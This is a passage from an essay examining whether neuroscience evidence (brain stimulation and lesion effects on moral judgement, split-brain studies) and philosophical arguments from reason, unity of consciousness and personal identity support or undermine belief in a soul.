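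In both experiments, TMS over this area made volunteers rate failed attempts to do harm as more permissible. TMS over a nearby area left their ratings almost the same as those of people who had no TMS. The effect was modest, and the volunteers still did not approve of attempted murder. Saxe told MIT News that TMS doesn't completely reverse people's moral judgements but "just biases them".

*Causal role of temporo-parietal junction for social behavior* (Soutschek and Mattes, 2025) pooled 94 papers on stimulating this area, with 4,073 participants. The average effect across all kinds of social behaviour was 0.33 standard deviations, which means the average stimulated person would score higher than about 63% of unstimulated people, against 50% if stimulation did nothing. TMS had stronger effects than weak electric currents passed through the scalp. The studies varied a great deal, and only some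 were about moral judgement.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023) used the weaker method to test whether the area also matters when people mean well, in *Breakdown of intention-based outcome evaluation after transient right temporoparietal junction deactivation*. Their 62 students watched one player divide 12 yuan (about $2) with another. A computer then swapped the two shares half the time, so a generous player might end up with most of the money. The students rated the first player's behaviour from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good), before and after 20 minutes of stimulation.

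Before stimulation, the students judged players by what they had offered, not by who ended up with the money. After a current meant to reduce activity in the area, students rated generous players about half a point lower, from 4.59 to 4.03 when the other player did well and from 4.43 to 3.95 when he did badly. Their ratings of selfish players didn't change. A current meant to increase activity and a sham current that lasted only 30 seconds had no such effect.

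This fits the idea that the area helps people take intentions into account, but it doesn't repeat the MIT result. Young's volunteers became more lenient about bad intentions, whereas the students became less impressed by good ones and judged bad ones as before. Leloup, Miletich and colleagues (2016) had already noted in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction* that stimulation sometimes changes judgements mainly of failed attempts and sometimes mainly of accidents. They suggest that the area may have more than one function.

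Results from the right side of the frontal lobes conflict more sharply. Jeurissen, Sack and colleagues (2014), in *TMS affects moral judgment, showing the role of DLPFC and TPJ*, used magnetic pulses to disturb the outer part of the right frontal lobe while volunteers were deciding. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, a review, reports that volunteers gave fewer utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas when the pulses came 2.5 seconds into the decision. When other researchers had disturbed the same area before the task, utilitarian answers became more common. The timing may explain the difference, but so may chance, because the samples were small.

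### What the scans of 2026 add

Two papers from October 2026 use brain scans to examine whether the brain has mechanisms specific to morality. *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) combines 50 papers. In 22, people faced dilemmas such as the trolley cases, and in the other 28 they mostly judged plainer cases, such as killing someone for money. Both kinds of task involved the middle of the prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction. Dilemmas drew more on the temporoparietal junction on both sides of the brain, while plain cases drew more on areas that include the left ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

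That last result is compatible with Koenigs's, even though his patients judged the plain cases normally and differed only on dilemmas, because an area can be active during a judgement that people could make without it. His patients could apparently condemn abandoning a baby by relying on rules they knew, even if healthy people usually also feel disgust. The tasks also differed, since people usually say what they would do in a dilemma but judge someone else in a plain case.

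*Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* (Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more closely controlled comparison. Volunteers in a scanner saw pairs of pictures and had to pick either the one that showed the worse moral violation or the one that covered more of the background. The pictures and the button presses were the same for both questions. The researchers measured the difficulty of each choice, or conflict, as 100% minus the difference between the two pictures. Two pictures that a volunteer had rated 80% and 30% for wrongness gave a conflict of 50%, and ratings of 80% and 75% gave a conflict of 95%.

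A single mathematical model fitted both kinds of choice. It resembles Schurger's model of the readiness potential, except that the quantity *x* now stands for how far the evidence favours one answer:

*x*(*t* + Δ*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *v*·Δ*t* + *c*·*ξ*·√Δ*t*

Here *v* is the average speed at which *x* moves towards the correct answer, and *c* and *ξ* again stand for random noise. The person answers when *x* reaches the threshold for either answer. In the version that fitted best, *v* was lower when the conflict was greater, so people answered more slowly and made more mistakes, whether the question was about wrongness or size.

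But brain activity differed between difficult moral choices and difficult size choices, and in the temporoparietal junction it changed in opposite directions. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the brain uses the same kind of decision process for both but carries it out differently.

A dualist can again say that the soul acts first, here by comparing the two wrongs, and that the brain's activity follows. She would have to add that the soul takes longer when the wrongs are almost equally bad, in just the way a noisy physical process does. This is possible, but nothing in the idea of a soul would lead us to expect it.

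### Weaknesses in the evidence

A serious limitation of these experiments is that hardly anyone in them had to do anything. It is easy to say you would shoot a sailor when the sailor is imaginary. Koenigs's and McCormick's questions also took the form "Would you...?", which asks people to predict what they would do as much as to judge what is right. *A causal role for right temporo-parietal junction in signaling moral conflict* (Obeso, Moisa and colleagues, 2018) is one exception to the use of invented stories. Its volunteers had to weigh money against moral values, for example by paying to support a good cause. The paper concludes that the right temporo-parietal junction signals a conflict between the two.

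Results from several independent groups are also preferable because Marc Hauser, a co-author of both Koenigs's study and the MIT study, left Harvard in 2011 after the university found him responsible for research misconduct. A US government office reached the same conclusion the following year. The case concerned research on monkeys and included neither of these two studies.

Other evidence has weakened a popular interpretation of the lesion studies. The psychologist Joshua Greene proposed that two processes produce our moral judgements. A quick, automatic process makes us recoil from pushing the man off the footbridge, and slower, deliberate reasoning leads us to conclude that five lives matter more than one. If so, people with less time or attention for reasoning should give fewer utilitarian answers. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*,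 pooled 68 studies of this prediction, with 14,003 participants. Researchers had people memorise patterns of dots while they judged, deprived them of sleep, hurried them, or told them to think carefully.

The overall effect was in the direction Greene predicted but was not statistically significant. The same was true when Rehren looked only at personal dilemmas, where the theory should work best. He also had to leave out four studies that lacked the necessary figures, and none of those had found a significant effect. His results cast doubt on the simple account in which emotion produces one answer, reasoning produces the other, and brain damage removes the emotion. They don't cast doubt on the answers Koenigs's patients gave, because none of the 68 studies interfered directly with the brain.

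The evidence supports the fairly limited claim that physical changes to the brain can alter some parts of moral judgement and leave others much as they were. The frontal lesion studies support this best. The stimulation studies also support it, but their effects are smaller and vary between experiments. Even this limited claim is a problem for anyone who thinks a soul makes moral judgements without help from the brain, because damage in two different places moved people's answers to the same questions in opposite directions, while most of their other abilities survived.

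### Has reasoning itself changed, or only what it works on?

A Thomist can answer, as with electrical stimulation, that only the material the intellect works on has changed. A judge who reads a false police report may reach the wrong verdict without reasoning badly. Likewise, a Thomist can say, Koenigs's patients reasoned well but without the usual warning from their emotions, and the volunteers in the TMS experiments reasoned well from a poor grasp of what people intended. Koenigs and colleagues give this reply some support, because they too place the damage in the emotional system rather than the rational one.

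The reply works less well for the TMS experiments. The volunteers were told that the man knew the bridge was unsafe, so they didn't need to work out what he believed. They had an accurate report but gave one of its main facts too little weight. Weighing an intention against a harmless result is a large part of what we ordinarily mean by moral reasoning. The Thomist could answer that TMS made the man's knowledge less vivid to the volunteers and so easier to overlook, and nobody has yet ruled that out.

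*Moral reasoning, moral decision‐making, and empathy in Korsakoff’s syndrome*, a study of people with a severe memory disorder, reviews earlier work on teenagers who had suffered head injuries. These teenagers reasoned less well than healthy teenagers when justifying their moral decisions. In some of the studies, they made the usual choices and only their justifications were worse, which is roughly the opposite of what the reply predicts. However, the poorer justifications could also reflect problems with memory or speech, or schooling disrupted by the injury.

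Outside morality, researchers have come closer to testing inference on its own. In 2009 Carlo Reverberi, Tim Shallice and their colleagues gave simple logic problems to people with frontal damage. Patients with damage to the outer part of the left frontal lobe did badly only if they also had trouble holding information in mind, which a Thomist would count as a problem with the material. But patients with damage near the middle of the frontal lobes did badly whether or not their memory was poor. Even those who could remember the premises, and had them in front of them, often couldn't tell what followed.

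The Thomist can always suggest some further bodily condition that the intellect needs and the damage has removed. But each addition leaves the intellect itself less to do. If emotion, memory, imagination, the weighing of intentions and the ability to see what follows all depend on the brain, it is hard to say what the immaterial part does. She may answer that it does the understanding and everything else is preparation, but Penfield's failure to evoke abstract thoughts gives that claim little support.

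### Explaining a judgement and justifying it

A brain scan can't show that it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge, because even a perfect scanner would measure only what happens in the brain. A neuroscientist might one day fully explain why Ann condemns the push and Ben approves of it, but she still wouldn't know which of them was right.

In Zhu's experiment, volunteers judged which picture covered more of the background, and the researchers could check their answers by counting pixels. Volunteers also judged which picture showed the worse moral wrong. The researchers had nothing similar to count for these choices, so they marked a choice as correct if it agreed with the volunteer's own earlier rating.

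Some philosophers have tried to draw moral conclusions from brain research. In a 2008 essay, Greene argued that we should distrust the feeling that stops us pushing the man. His scans and other studies suggested that the feeling is a response to harming someone close up, by our own force, and he thought that closeness and force could make no moral difference. Selim Berker pointed out in 2009 that the argument depends on this last claim, which no scan supports, and that anyone who already accepts it can criticise the feeling without any neuroscience.

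Explaining a judgement doesn't justify it, but that isn't evidence for a soul. A chemist could analyse all the ink in a schoolboy's exercise book without learning whether his sums were right, yet the book is only paper and ink. We need arithmetic to check the sums, just as we need moral argument to assess a moral judgement. Even if we learned that Ann's soul had produced her verdict, we would still have to ask whether it was right.

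A believer in the soul can also argue that truths about right and wrong, if there are any, don't seem to be physical objects, so perhaps only a non-physical mind could know them. Some physicalists reply that physical facts, such as who suffers and how much, determine what is right. Others deny that there are moral truths of the kind the argument requires.

Someone can believe in non-physical moral truths without believing in non-physical minds. Many mathematicians think that numbers are not physical, but they don't conclude that a calculator needs a non-physical part to do arithmetic. How a brain could learn about moral truths that have no physical effects is a puzzle. The same puzzle arises for a soul, because merely being non-physical wouldn't give it knowledge of those truths.

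### The argument from reason

A more ambitious argument is meant to show that physicalists can't trust any reasoning, including their own. Its best-known version is in *Miracles* (1947) by C.S. Lewis, the Oxford literary scholar and Christian writer. If we learn that a man believes all black dogs are dangerous only because one bit him as a child, we stop treating his belief as a reason to avoid them. Lewis argued that if physical causes fully explained our beliefs, they would undermine all of them in this way. Victor Reppert, an American philosopher, revived the argument in *C.S. Lewis's Dangerous Idea* (2003).

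1. Nobody holds a belief because of the grounds for it if non-rational causes fully explain why she holds it.
2. If physicalism is true, events in the brain, which are non-rational causes, fully explain every belief.
3. So if physicalism is true, nobody holds any belief because of the grounds for it.
4. But people do hold some beliefs because of the grounds for them, and a physicalist who argues for her view has to assume that she does.

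The conclusion is that physicalism is false, and the argument would apply to moral beliefs as much as to any others. If brain events fully explain why Ann condemns the man at the bridge, then on this argument the reason she condemns him is not that he knew the bridge was unsafe.

Elizabeth Anscombe answered Lewis at a meeting of the Oxford Socratic Club in February 1948. She was a young philosopher, a student of Wittgenstein and a devout Catholic with no wish to defend materialism. One of her two main criticisms was that Lewis had confused irrational causes with non-rational ones. Fear and wishful thinking are irrational, and we rightly distrust beliefs that come from them. The firing of a nerve cell is non-rational, like the movement of a hand that writes out a proof, and gives us no reason to distrust the resulting belief.

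She also argued that "Why does he believe that?" can be a question about what caused the man's belief or about his grounds for it. Whether the grounds support the belief depends on what they are and what follows from them, and we can check this without knowing anything about his brain. A full answer about causes therefore leaves the question about grounds open, and the two answers don't compete.

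Lewis rewrote the chapter in response to the criticism for the 1960 edition. He now distinguished two uses of "because". In "Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday", it gives a cause. In "Grandfather must be ill today because he hasn't got up yet", it gives a ground for believing he is ill, since staying in bed doesn't make him ill. Lewis argued that when someone draws a conclusion, the ground has to be a cause as well. A man who holds a belief only because of a blow to the head hasn't reasoned his way to it, even if he has excellent grounds for it. Anscombe later praised the new version as honest and serious, although she still thought it left important questions unexamined.

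The revised argument is much better, and Anscombe's distinction alone doesn't answer it. Physicalists have to explain how grounds can affect what a brain does. They usually answer that a physical process can follow reasons because of how its parts are organised. When someone types 7 + 5 into a calculator, voltages in its circuits fully explain why it displays 12. But the circuits are arranged so that the voltages change according to the rules of addition, so it would have displayed 13 for 7 + 6. It would be a mistake to conclude from the electrical explanation that the calculator isn't really following arithmetic.

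This also explains why we distrust a belief caused by a blow to the head, since the person would hold it whatever the evidence was. The TMS experiments show a milder form of the same effect. Normally, a volunteer's verdict on the man at the bridge depends heavily on whether the man knew the bridge was unsafe. The magnetic pulses slightly reduced this dependence. If physicalists are right, brain events fully caused the verdict with or without the pulses, but the undisturbed brain responded better to a relevant fact. Premise 1 is therefore false as it stands, because non-rational causes undermine a belief only when they make it insensitive to its grounds.

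Reppert replies that the calculator's rationality comes from people. Engineers designed it to add, and the marks on its screen mean "12" only to someone who reads them that way. Unless God designed the brain, nobody designed it to reason. The philosopher Fred Dretske illustrated the difficulty with a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass breaks because of the pitch and would break even if she sang nonsense. Perhaps the meaning of a thought also has no effect on what the brain does next.

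Dretske thought that, through learning, what a brain state means can come to help explain behavior. Suppose a child puts her foot through a rotten step. Afterwards, the brain state that the sight of rotten wood produces in her makes her step back, which it didn't do before. It now has this effect because it indicates rotten wood. If it had indicated fresh paint, her brain would not have linked it to stepping back. What the state indicates therefore helps to explain why her brain now works as it does. The state can mean something without a designer or anyone reading her brain from outside.

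It is harder to explain how a brain state can be about justice or an infinite series of numbers than how it can be about a rotten step. Philosophers have proposed several physicalist theories of how brain states come to be about such abstract things, but none has won general agreement. A defender of the argument from reason can fairly press this point.

James Ross, a Thomist, argued in 1992 that our thinking isn't wholly a physical process, using an idea he took partly from Saul Kripke. Every calculator has handled only a limited range of sums. Its behaviour so far fits addition, but it also fits a strange rule that agrees with addition up to some enormous number and then always gives the answer 5. Ross argued that the physical facts about the machine don't settle which rule it is following, since it would wear out or run out of memory before the difference showed. Our thinking differs, he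 held, because when we add, we definitely mean addition.

Physicalists can question both steps. The way the calculator's parts work together may make addition a much better account of what it does than the strange rule, just as an engineer can tell a faulty clock from a device built to keep odd time. It also isn't clear that our own thoughts are as definite as they seem. Kripke's original puzzle was about people. Nothing in a person's past behaviour or experience seemed to him to settle which rule she meant. Ross replied that if nobody ever definitely adds or draws a valid inference, we have no sound arguments left, including any argument against him. That is a strong reply to someone who denies that thoughts have definite meanings, but a physicalist who thinks brain states can have definite meanings needn't accept it.

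Even if Ross or Reppert is right about physicalism, a soul doesn't automatically solve the problem. Suppose a state of Ann's soul causes her to condemn the man at the bridge. We can ask, as Lewis did about brain states, whether that state produces her verdict because the man knew the danger or would have produced it anyway. A dualist can say that responding to reasons is what souls do, with no further explanation. Physicalists can at least explain how some physical systems respond to some reasons, and they can identify brain areas where damage changes how people respond to them.

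## Does the unity of consciousness require a soul?

One argument for the soul, older than the argument from reason, starts from the fact that a person experiences together everything she is conscious of at one moment. A woman at a concert sees the violinist's bow move and hears the note in a single experience. Philosophers call this the unity of consciousness. Some dualists argue that nothing with parts could have such an experience. Since the brain has parts, they conclude that the experience must belong to something else.

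### Descartes and Hasker

Descartes used a simpler version of the argument in *Meditation VI*. Any body can be divided, at least in thought, but he called the mind "utterly indivisible" because he could find no parts in himself when he considered himself only as a thinking thing. He argued that losing a foot takes nothing away from the mind, and that willing, understanding and sensing are not parts of it, since the same mind does all three. If bodies are divisible and minds are not, then minds are not bodies. Philosophers often call a thing without parts "simple", though Rozemond (2016) points out in *Divisibility* that Descartes never used that word for the mind.

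The argument is weakest where it infers that the mind has no parts because introspection finds none. People can't find their own neurons by introspection either, but they have them. Brain damage can also cause a person to lose one mental ability and keep the rest, which is at least a little like losing a part.

Hasker's modern argument doesn't depend on looking inward for parts. In outline it runs as follows.

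1. A person is aware of her whole visual field at once, as one experience.
2. A system of parts can't have one experience in this way, because whatever the system does is only a matter of what its parts do.
3. The brain is a system of physical parts.
4. So the subject of the experience is not the brain.

Hasker concludes that the subject of experience and thought is non-physical. According to Closer To Truth, he thinks the brain generates a single "field of consciousness", which then becomes that subject. Rickabaugh (2018), in *Against Emergent Dualism*, rejects Hasker's account of the soul's origin but agrees that his argument leads to substance dualism.

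Most physicalists accept that experience is unified and that the brain has parts, so the argument depends on the claim that a system of parts can't have one experience. William James illustrated this claim in 1890 by imagining twelve people who are each told one word of a twelve-word sentence. However hard they think, none of them will be thinking the whole sentence. Dualists say the same is true of billions of neurons, each doing its own small job.

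Neurons constantly exchange signals, unlike James's twelve people, who can't pass their words to one another. But exchange alone doesn't produce a single mind, because twelve people who discuss the sentence don't become a thirteenth mind. Physicalists therefore have to say what kind of exchange produces a single experience, and the rival theories of consciousness are attempts to do that. Hasker's argument, however, requires the much stronger claim that no kind of exchange could produce one. Immanuel Kant objected to this sort of reasoning in 1781, writing that, for all we can tell from the idea of a thought, many things acting together might produce one thought, just as the motions of a body's parts make up the motion of the body.

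Dualists also face the question of why having no parts should unify a subject's experiences, since a thing without parts might have several experiences but never have them at once. One way to investigate is to cut the connections between the two halves of a brain and see what happens to the experiences.

### The operation and one trial

The corpus callosum is a thick band of nerve fibres that joins the two hemispheres of the brain. Sperry (1977), in *Forebrain Commissurotomy and Conscious Awareness*, put the number of fibres at over 200 million. Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum in people with severe epilepsy to stop seizures spreading from one side of the brain to the other. People who have had the operation are called split-brain patients.

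Doctors who examined such patients in the early 1940s found no consistent symptoms. The American neuroscientist Roger Sperry and his colleagues then tried the operation on cats and monkeys and found that each hemisphere learned separately. With filters in front of a monkey's eyes, the researchers could teach one hemisphere to choose circles and avoid crosses while the other learned the reverse from the same trials.

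In the 1960s Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others began testing human patients. Their tests relied on the brain's wiring: each hemisphere sees the opposite half of the scene, each mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left one can speak. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this kind.

1. The patient stares at a point in the middle of a screen.
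2. The word "hot" flashes to the left of the point and "dog" to the right, too briefly for her to move her eyes.
3. Her right hemisphere receives "hot" and her left hemisphere receives "dog".
4. The experimenter asks what she saw, and she says "dog".
5. The experimenter asks her to draw what she saw with her left hand, and she draws a fire.

She never mentions or draws a hot dog. Each word has had its effect, but apparently nothing in her has read the two together.

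Sperry concluded that the operation leaves "two conscious minds or selves within the one cranium". He had noticed that when a patient gave a wrong answer aloud, she might shake her head in disgust, as if her right hemisphere had heard the answer and knew better. Some patients could also answer questions with the right hemisphere. *A divided mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) described a teenager known as P.S., who had good language skills on both sides, as the first patient who clearly had double conscious processes. P.S. said aloud that he wanted to be a draughtsman, but when the researchers asked his right hemisphere what he wanted to be, his left hand spelled out "automobile race" in letter tiles.

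Penfield and the physiologist John Eccles were among those who disagreed, because they thought the patient still had one conscious self, based either in the speaking hemisphere or in the brainstem. If only the left hemisphere is conscious, an automaton drew the fire. The British philosopher Derek Parfit replied in *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons* that people who lose the whole left hemisphere can do roughly what the right hemisphere does in split-brain patients, and nobody supposes that they are unconscious. The right hemispheres of two of Sperry's patients also understood single spoken words, one about as well as an average eleven-year-old and the other about as well as an average sixteen-year-old.

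### Pinto's challenge

Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients behave normally and say that they feel unchanged, which is odd if a second person now shares their body. *Split brain* (2017), a study of two patients by Yair Pinto and his colleagues, added experimental evidence. As expected, the patients could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But they could report that something had appeared anywhere in view, and where, equally well with either hand or aloud. On the textbook account, the speaking hemisphere should have no information about a shape on the left.

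In *Split-Brain*, a review by researchers from both sides of the debate, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) describe a patient who was better at matching pictures to one another when they appeared on the left, and better at matching them to words when they appeared on the right. Again, it didn't matter which hand the patient used. Pinto's team concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious agent, rather like someone watching a film whose sound is out of sync with the picture.

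Volz, Hillyard, Gazzaniga and colleagues (2018) proposed other explanations in their reply, *Unifying control over the body*. Either hemisphere can make simple pointing movements with either hand. Rough information about position can also cross through deeper structures that surgeons leave intact. And the hemispheres may learn to signal to each other through tiny movements of the eyes or face, called cross-cueing. One patient, L.B., could say aloud which number from 2 to 9 had flashed on his left, but larger numbers took him longer. He said he counted silently until one number "stood out".

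Pinto's group had answered that the patients' hands responded just as quickly when the information had to cross over, which seems to leave no time for cueing. Volz and colleagues replied that the patients had had many years to practise, and that Pinto's group had not given response times for the spoken answers. They also pointed to a visual search experiment in which split-brain patients found a target about twice as fast when the researchers divided the display between the two halves of their visual field. Healthy people gained nothing from the division, so the patients seem to have been running two searches at once.

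### How few fibres are enough?

Bekir and colleagues tested four new patients in Germany between six months and six years after surgery. Three had a completely cut corpus callosum. The fourth, B.T., still had about a centimetre of it at the back. According to UC Santa Barbara, the surgeon had meant to cut all of it but stopped because an artery was becoming congested.

In one test, an experimenter touched one of the blindfolded patient's fingers. She then had to show the place on the same hand, which needs only one hemisphere, or the matching place on the other hand, which needs both. In another test, she had to name objects she felt with her left hand, which requires information to reach the speaking hemisphere.

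| Patient | Corpus callosum | Touch, same hand | Touch, other hand | Objects named with left hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B.T. | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| N.R. | Fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
| T.J. | Fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 1 |
| L.J. | Fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

T.J. could accurately locate touches on her left hand in the touch test, where guessing would be right 20–25% of the time. But when she was given an object to name with that hand, she said she felt nothing there. She also failed to copy simple block patterns with her right hand and blamed her eyesight, then quickly copied most of them with her left.

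Many of these tests had few trials because the experimenters stopped when patients became tired or frustrated. But B.T.'s results are very different from the others', and brain scans support them. Santander, Bekir and colleagues found in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* that activity in his two hemispheres was still closely linked, whereas a complete cut disrupted the links throughout the brain. The researchers had expected B.T. to combine only visual information, because fibres at the back of the callosum mostly serve vision. They suggest that his brain had reorganised itself around the remaining fibres in the six years since his operation. Sperry reported in 1977 that a one-centimetre strand was enough to keep perception integrated in animals.

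The new results strengthen the classic findings, but the dispute with Pinto's side continues. Both sides spoke in March 2026 at a symposium described in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026). Michael Miller reported that some of the German patients showed no sign of unified control when they did a version of Pinto's task while a camera tracked their eyes. Edward de Haan, Pinto's colleague, reported that his patients' answers did not depend on which hand they used, even in trials where they felt very confident. Differences between the patients may explain the conflicting results. According to Neuroskeptic, Pinto has said that people who had the operation decades ago may have regained some integration since.

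Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who supports integrated information theory, drew a bolder conclusion at the symposium. According to that theory, as the surgeon cuts through the callosum, there must be a moment when cutting a few more fibres turns one mind into two. The theory would predict a patient like B.T. just before that moment. However, one patient with a centimetre of callosum left can't show that the change is sudden, and the tests measure how well the hemispheres share information, not how many minds there are.

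### One indivisible soul and three readings

De Haan and colleagues, who include Pinto and several of his critics, agreed in 2020 that the evidence could not settle whether split-brain patients have one consciousness or two. They also took seriously the possibility that a patient's consciousness is partly unified. According to Sperry, moods pass quickly between the hemispheres, but the identity of an object usually does not. Perhaps a patient's two streams of consciousness share some experiences and not others. The philosopher Thomas Nagel had gone further in 1971, arguing that no whole number of minds fits these patients.

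| Reading | What happens in the patient | What a believer in an indivisible soul can say |
|---|---|---|
| Two streams | Each hemisphere has its own stream of consciousness | One soul has both streams but can't combine them, or there are now two souls |
| One stream | One subject sees everything but can't compare left with right | One soul receives badly combined information |
| Partly unified | The streams share some experiences, such as moods, but not others | One soul can combine some of its experiences but not all |

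The one-stream reading suits dualists best, and some have welcomed it. Mind Matters (2023), a website opposed to materialism, cites Pinto against the idea of two minds. But one mind after the operation would not be evidence for a soul, because many connections between the hemispheres remain below the cortex, and a physicalist can say that these are enough to sustain one consciousness.

If there are two streams of consciousness, it is awkward to say that there are now two souls. The old soul can't have split, because it has no parts, so a new one must have arrived. Parfit imagined a student who can switch off the link between her hemispheres. She does this during a physics exam, works on two solutions at once, one with each hand, then switches the link back on and remembers doing both. On the two-soul view, a soul would come into existence during the exam and then vanish, and the remaining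 soul would have its memories.

Most dualists would therefore rather say there is only one soul. Jeff McMahan, a philosopher who rejects souls, argued that they can't, because "a single soul cannot have a divided consciousness". If a soul is whatever is conscious of certain things, then things that aren't experienced together must belong to different souls.

Hershenov and Taylor, in *Split Brains*, reply that McMahan assumes all of a soul's thoughts must be conscious together. On their account, the soul needs the brain to think, and it can connect two thoughts only if the brain connects the tissue they depend on. Cutting the corpus callosum therefore leaves one soul thinking the thoughts of both hemispheres but unable to compare them. Hershenov and Taylor liken this to forgetting, since a woman who can't recall a name she knew yesterday still has the same soul.

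This answer is consistent and fits the embodied-dependence version of the instrument theory. The comparison with forgetting is imperfect, though. The forgetful woman isn't aware of the name now, while the patient's soul would be aware of "hot" and "dog" at the same moment and still unable to put them together, which is hard to imagine but not contradictory.

A more serious problem is that this answer weakens the argument from unity. Hasker argued that experience must belong to something that isn't a system of parts, because otherwise it could not be unified. But if a soul without parts can have two separate streams of experience, then having no parts is not what unifies experiences. On Hershenov and Taylor's account, working connections in the brain do that, while the soul is the one subject to whom both streams belong. Yet the unity that the woman at the concert notices is that of seeing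 and hearing together, and a surgeon can remove that kind of unity by cutting nerve fibres.

But on Hasker's own theory, the brain produces a soul as a magnet produces its field, so dividing the brain might produce two souls, just as cutting a magnet in half makes two magnets, each with its own field. A dualist who accepts this gives up the claim that the mind is indivisible, which was Descartes's reason for thinking that it could not be a body.

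De Haan and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a split-brain patient would choose one of four options and show her choice only by imagining a particular scene, while a scanner read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the two hemispheres regularly chose differently, it would be much harder to maintain that the patient is a single conscious agent. Hershenov and Taylor could still say that one soul had made both choices, but a soul that unknowingly makes two conflicting choices at once is very different from what most believers mean by a self.

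### Parfit's argument against the Ego

Parfit wrote that the split-brain cases first drew him into philosophy. He used them to decide between two theories of what a person is. On the Ego Theory, a person's experiences belong together because one subject has them all, and in the best-known version this subject is a soul. On the Bundle Theory, a person's life is a long series of thoughts and sensations linked by cause and effect, as when an experience produces a later memory of it, and there is no further subject that has them. Parfit credited the Buddha with the first Bundle Theory.

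Parfit imagined a patient looking at a screen that is red on one side and blue on the other. Asked how many colours she sees, she writes "Only one" with both hands. Asked which, she writes "Red" with one hand and "Blue" with the other. Parfit took her to have two streams of consciousness, one in which she sees red and is aware of moving one hand, and another in which she sees blue and is aware of moving the other hand.

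Ego Theorists need to explain why seeing red goes with moving one hand and not with seeing blue. They can't say it is because the same person sees red and moves the hand, since the patient also sees blue. So they must suppose that she contains two subjects of experience, neither of which is a person. Parfit thought there was little reason to believe in such subjects, which he called "idle cogs". Bundle Theorists only need to say that there are two states of awareness, each an awareness of several experiences. Any full description of the patient would have to mention those states anyway.

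Parfit rightly said this was not a refutation. His argument requires the patient to have two streams of consciousness, which Pinto denies. An Ego Theorist could also object that Parfit asserts that one state of awareness can take in several experiences, without explaining how. Physicalists can partly fill this gap by pointing to the fibres whose loss divides the patient's awareness, but they can't yet explain why a shared signal should amount to a shared experience.

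### Swinburne's divided brain

Swinburne thinks that dividing a brain supports belief in the soul. This argument is separate from his argument that we can conceive of ourselves without bodies. It concerns what makes someone the same person over time, not whether her mental states are brain states.

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole brain hemisphere, and the patient survives. The argument starts from an imagined case in which they take out both of Alexandra's hemispheres and put the left one into Alex's empty skull and the right one into Sandra's.

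1. Both resulting people have part of Alexandra's brain and, probably, most of her memories and character.
2. They can't both be Alexandra, because they are two people and she is one.
3. Either of them might be her, and even complete knowledge of where every piece of her brain went would not tell us which.
4. So something other than her material parts makes a person Alexandra, and that can only be a non-physical part, her soul.

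In *The Evolution of the Soul*, quoted in *Arguments for (Persisting) Substance Dualism*, Swinburne says that if someone divides a person's brain, we may have views about which of the two resulting people is the original, "but we could be wrong". He writes on OUPblog that we go where our soul goes, which is normally where our brain goes, but that nobody can know where the soul went when the brain is divided.

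Swinburne assumes that there must be a right answer which the physical facts leave out. Parfit denied this, comparing persons to clubs. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some people start one with the same name and the same rules. Someone who knows everything that happened has nothing left to find out about whether it is the same club, so Parfit called this an "empty question". About his own imagined division, he decided that neither of the two people would be him, but that this would be about as good as ordinary survival, since each would preserve all that he cared about in surviving. On David Lewis's alternative physicalist view, there were two people all along, who shared a body until the operation, as two roads may share a stretch before they fork.

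Either answer is hard to accept about oneself. Suppose Alexandra learns that Alex will wake in agony and Sandra in comfort. She will surely feel that there is a fact about whether she will suffer, and being told that it depends on how people choose to talk won't reassure her. This feeling is the best support for Swinburne's assumption, and Parfit admitted that his own view is hard to believe.

He thought the feeling was mistaken, and gave another case against it. In a series of imagined operations, surgeons replace 1% of someone's cells with exact copies, then 2%, and so on up to 100%. If there is always a definite answer to whether she survives, then at some percentage a few more cells must make the difference between living and dying. Nobody could discover which percentage, because at every stage the person who woke up would believe that she was the original. A dualist can accept a hidden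 cut-off, since the soul may leave at some point, but cannot say where or why.

Olson (2018), in *Swinburne's brain transplants*, objects to an earlier step in the argument. The argument requires that Alexandra could be the person with the left hemisphere, and could equally be the person with the right one, while every physical fact stays the same. Olson argues that Swinburne hasn't established the claims about possibility he relies on, and that the method he proposes for doing so can't succeed. We can't tell which of the two is Alexandra, but that doesn't show that either could be, and perhaps neither could.

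The case also divides dualists. Hershenov and Taylor use it against those who, like Hasker, think the brain generates the soul. If each hemisphere can support a soul after the operation, such dualists have to explain why an undivided brain doesn't produce two. Hershenov and Taylor think it simpler to say that God gives a normal body one soul and supplies another when a divided brain ends up in two bodies. But they have to explain why, on their view, the split-brain patient has only one soul, since her hemispheres are also disconnected. They can answer that she still has one body and an intact brainstem, but then they too are using physical facts to decide how many souls there are.

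## How could a soul act on the brain?

If a cook's soul decides to put her burnt hand under the cold tap, it has to change something in her brain to move her arm. In May 1643, Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia wrote to Descartes to ask how a soul could do this.

Princess Elisabeth reasoned in her letters to Descartes, which Jonathan Bennett has put into modern English as *Correspondence between Descartes and Princess Elisabeth* (2017), that a thing's movement depends on how it is pushed and on the surface and shape of the thing pushing it. Pushing requires contact, and only a thing that takes up space has a surface. Descartes had written that the soul takes up no space, so she couldn't see how it could move the "spirits", the fine matter that he thought travelled through the nerves.

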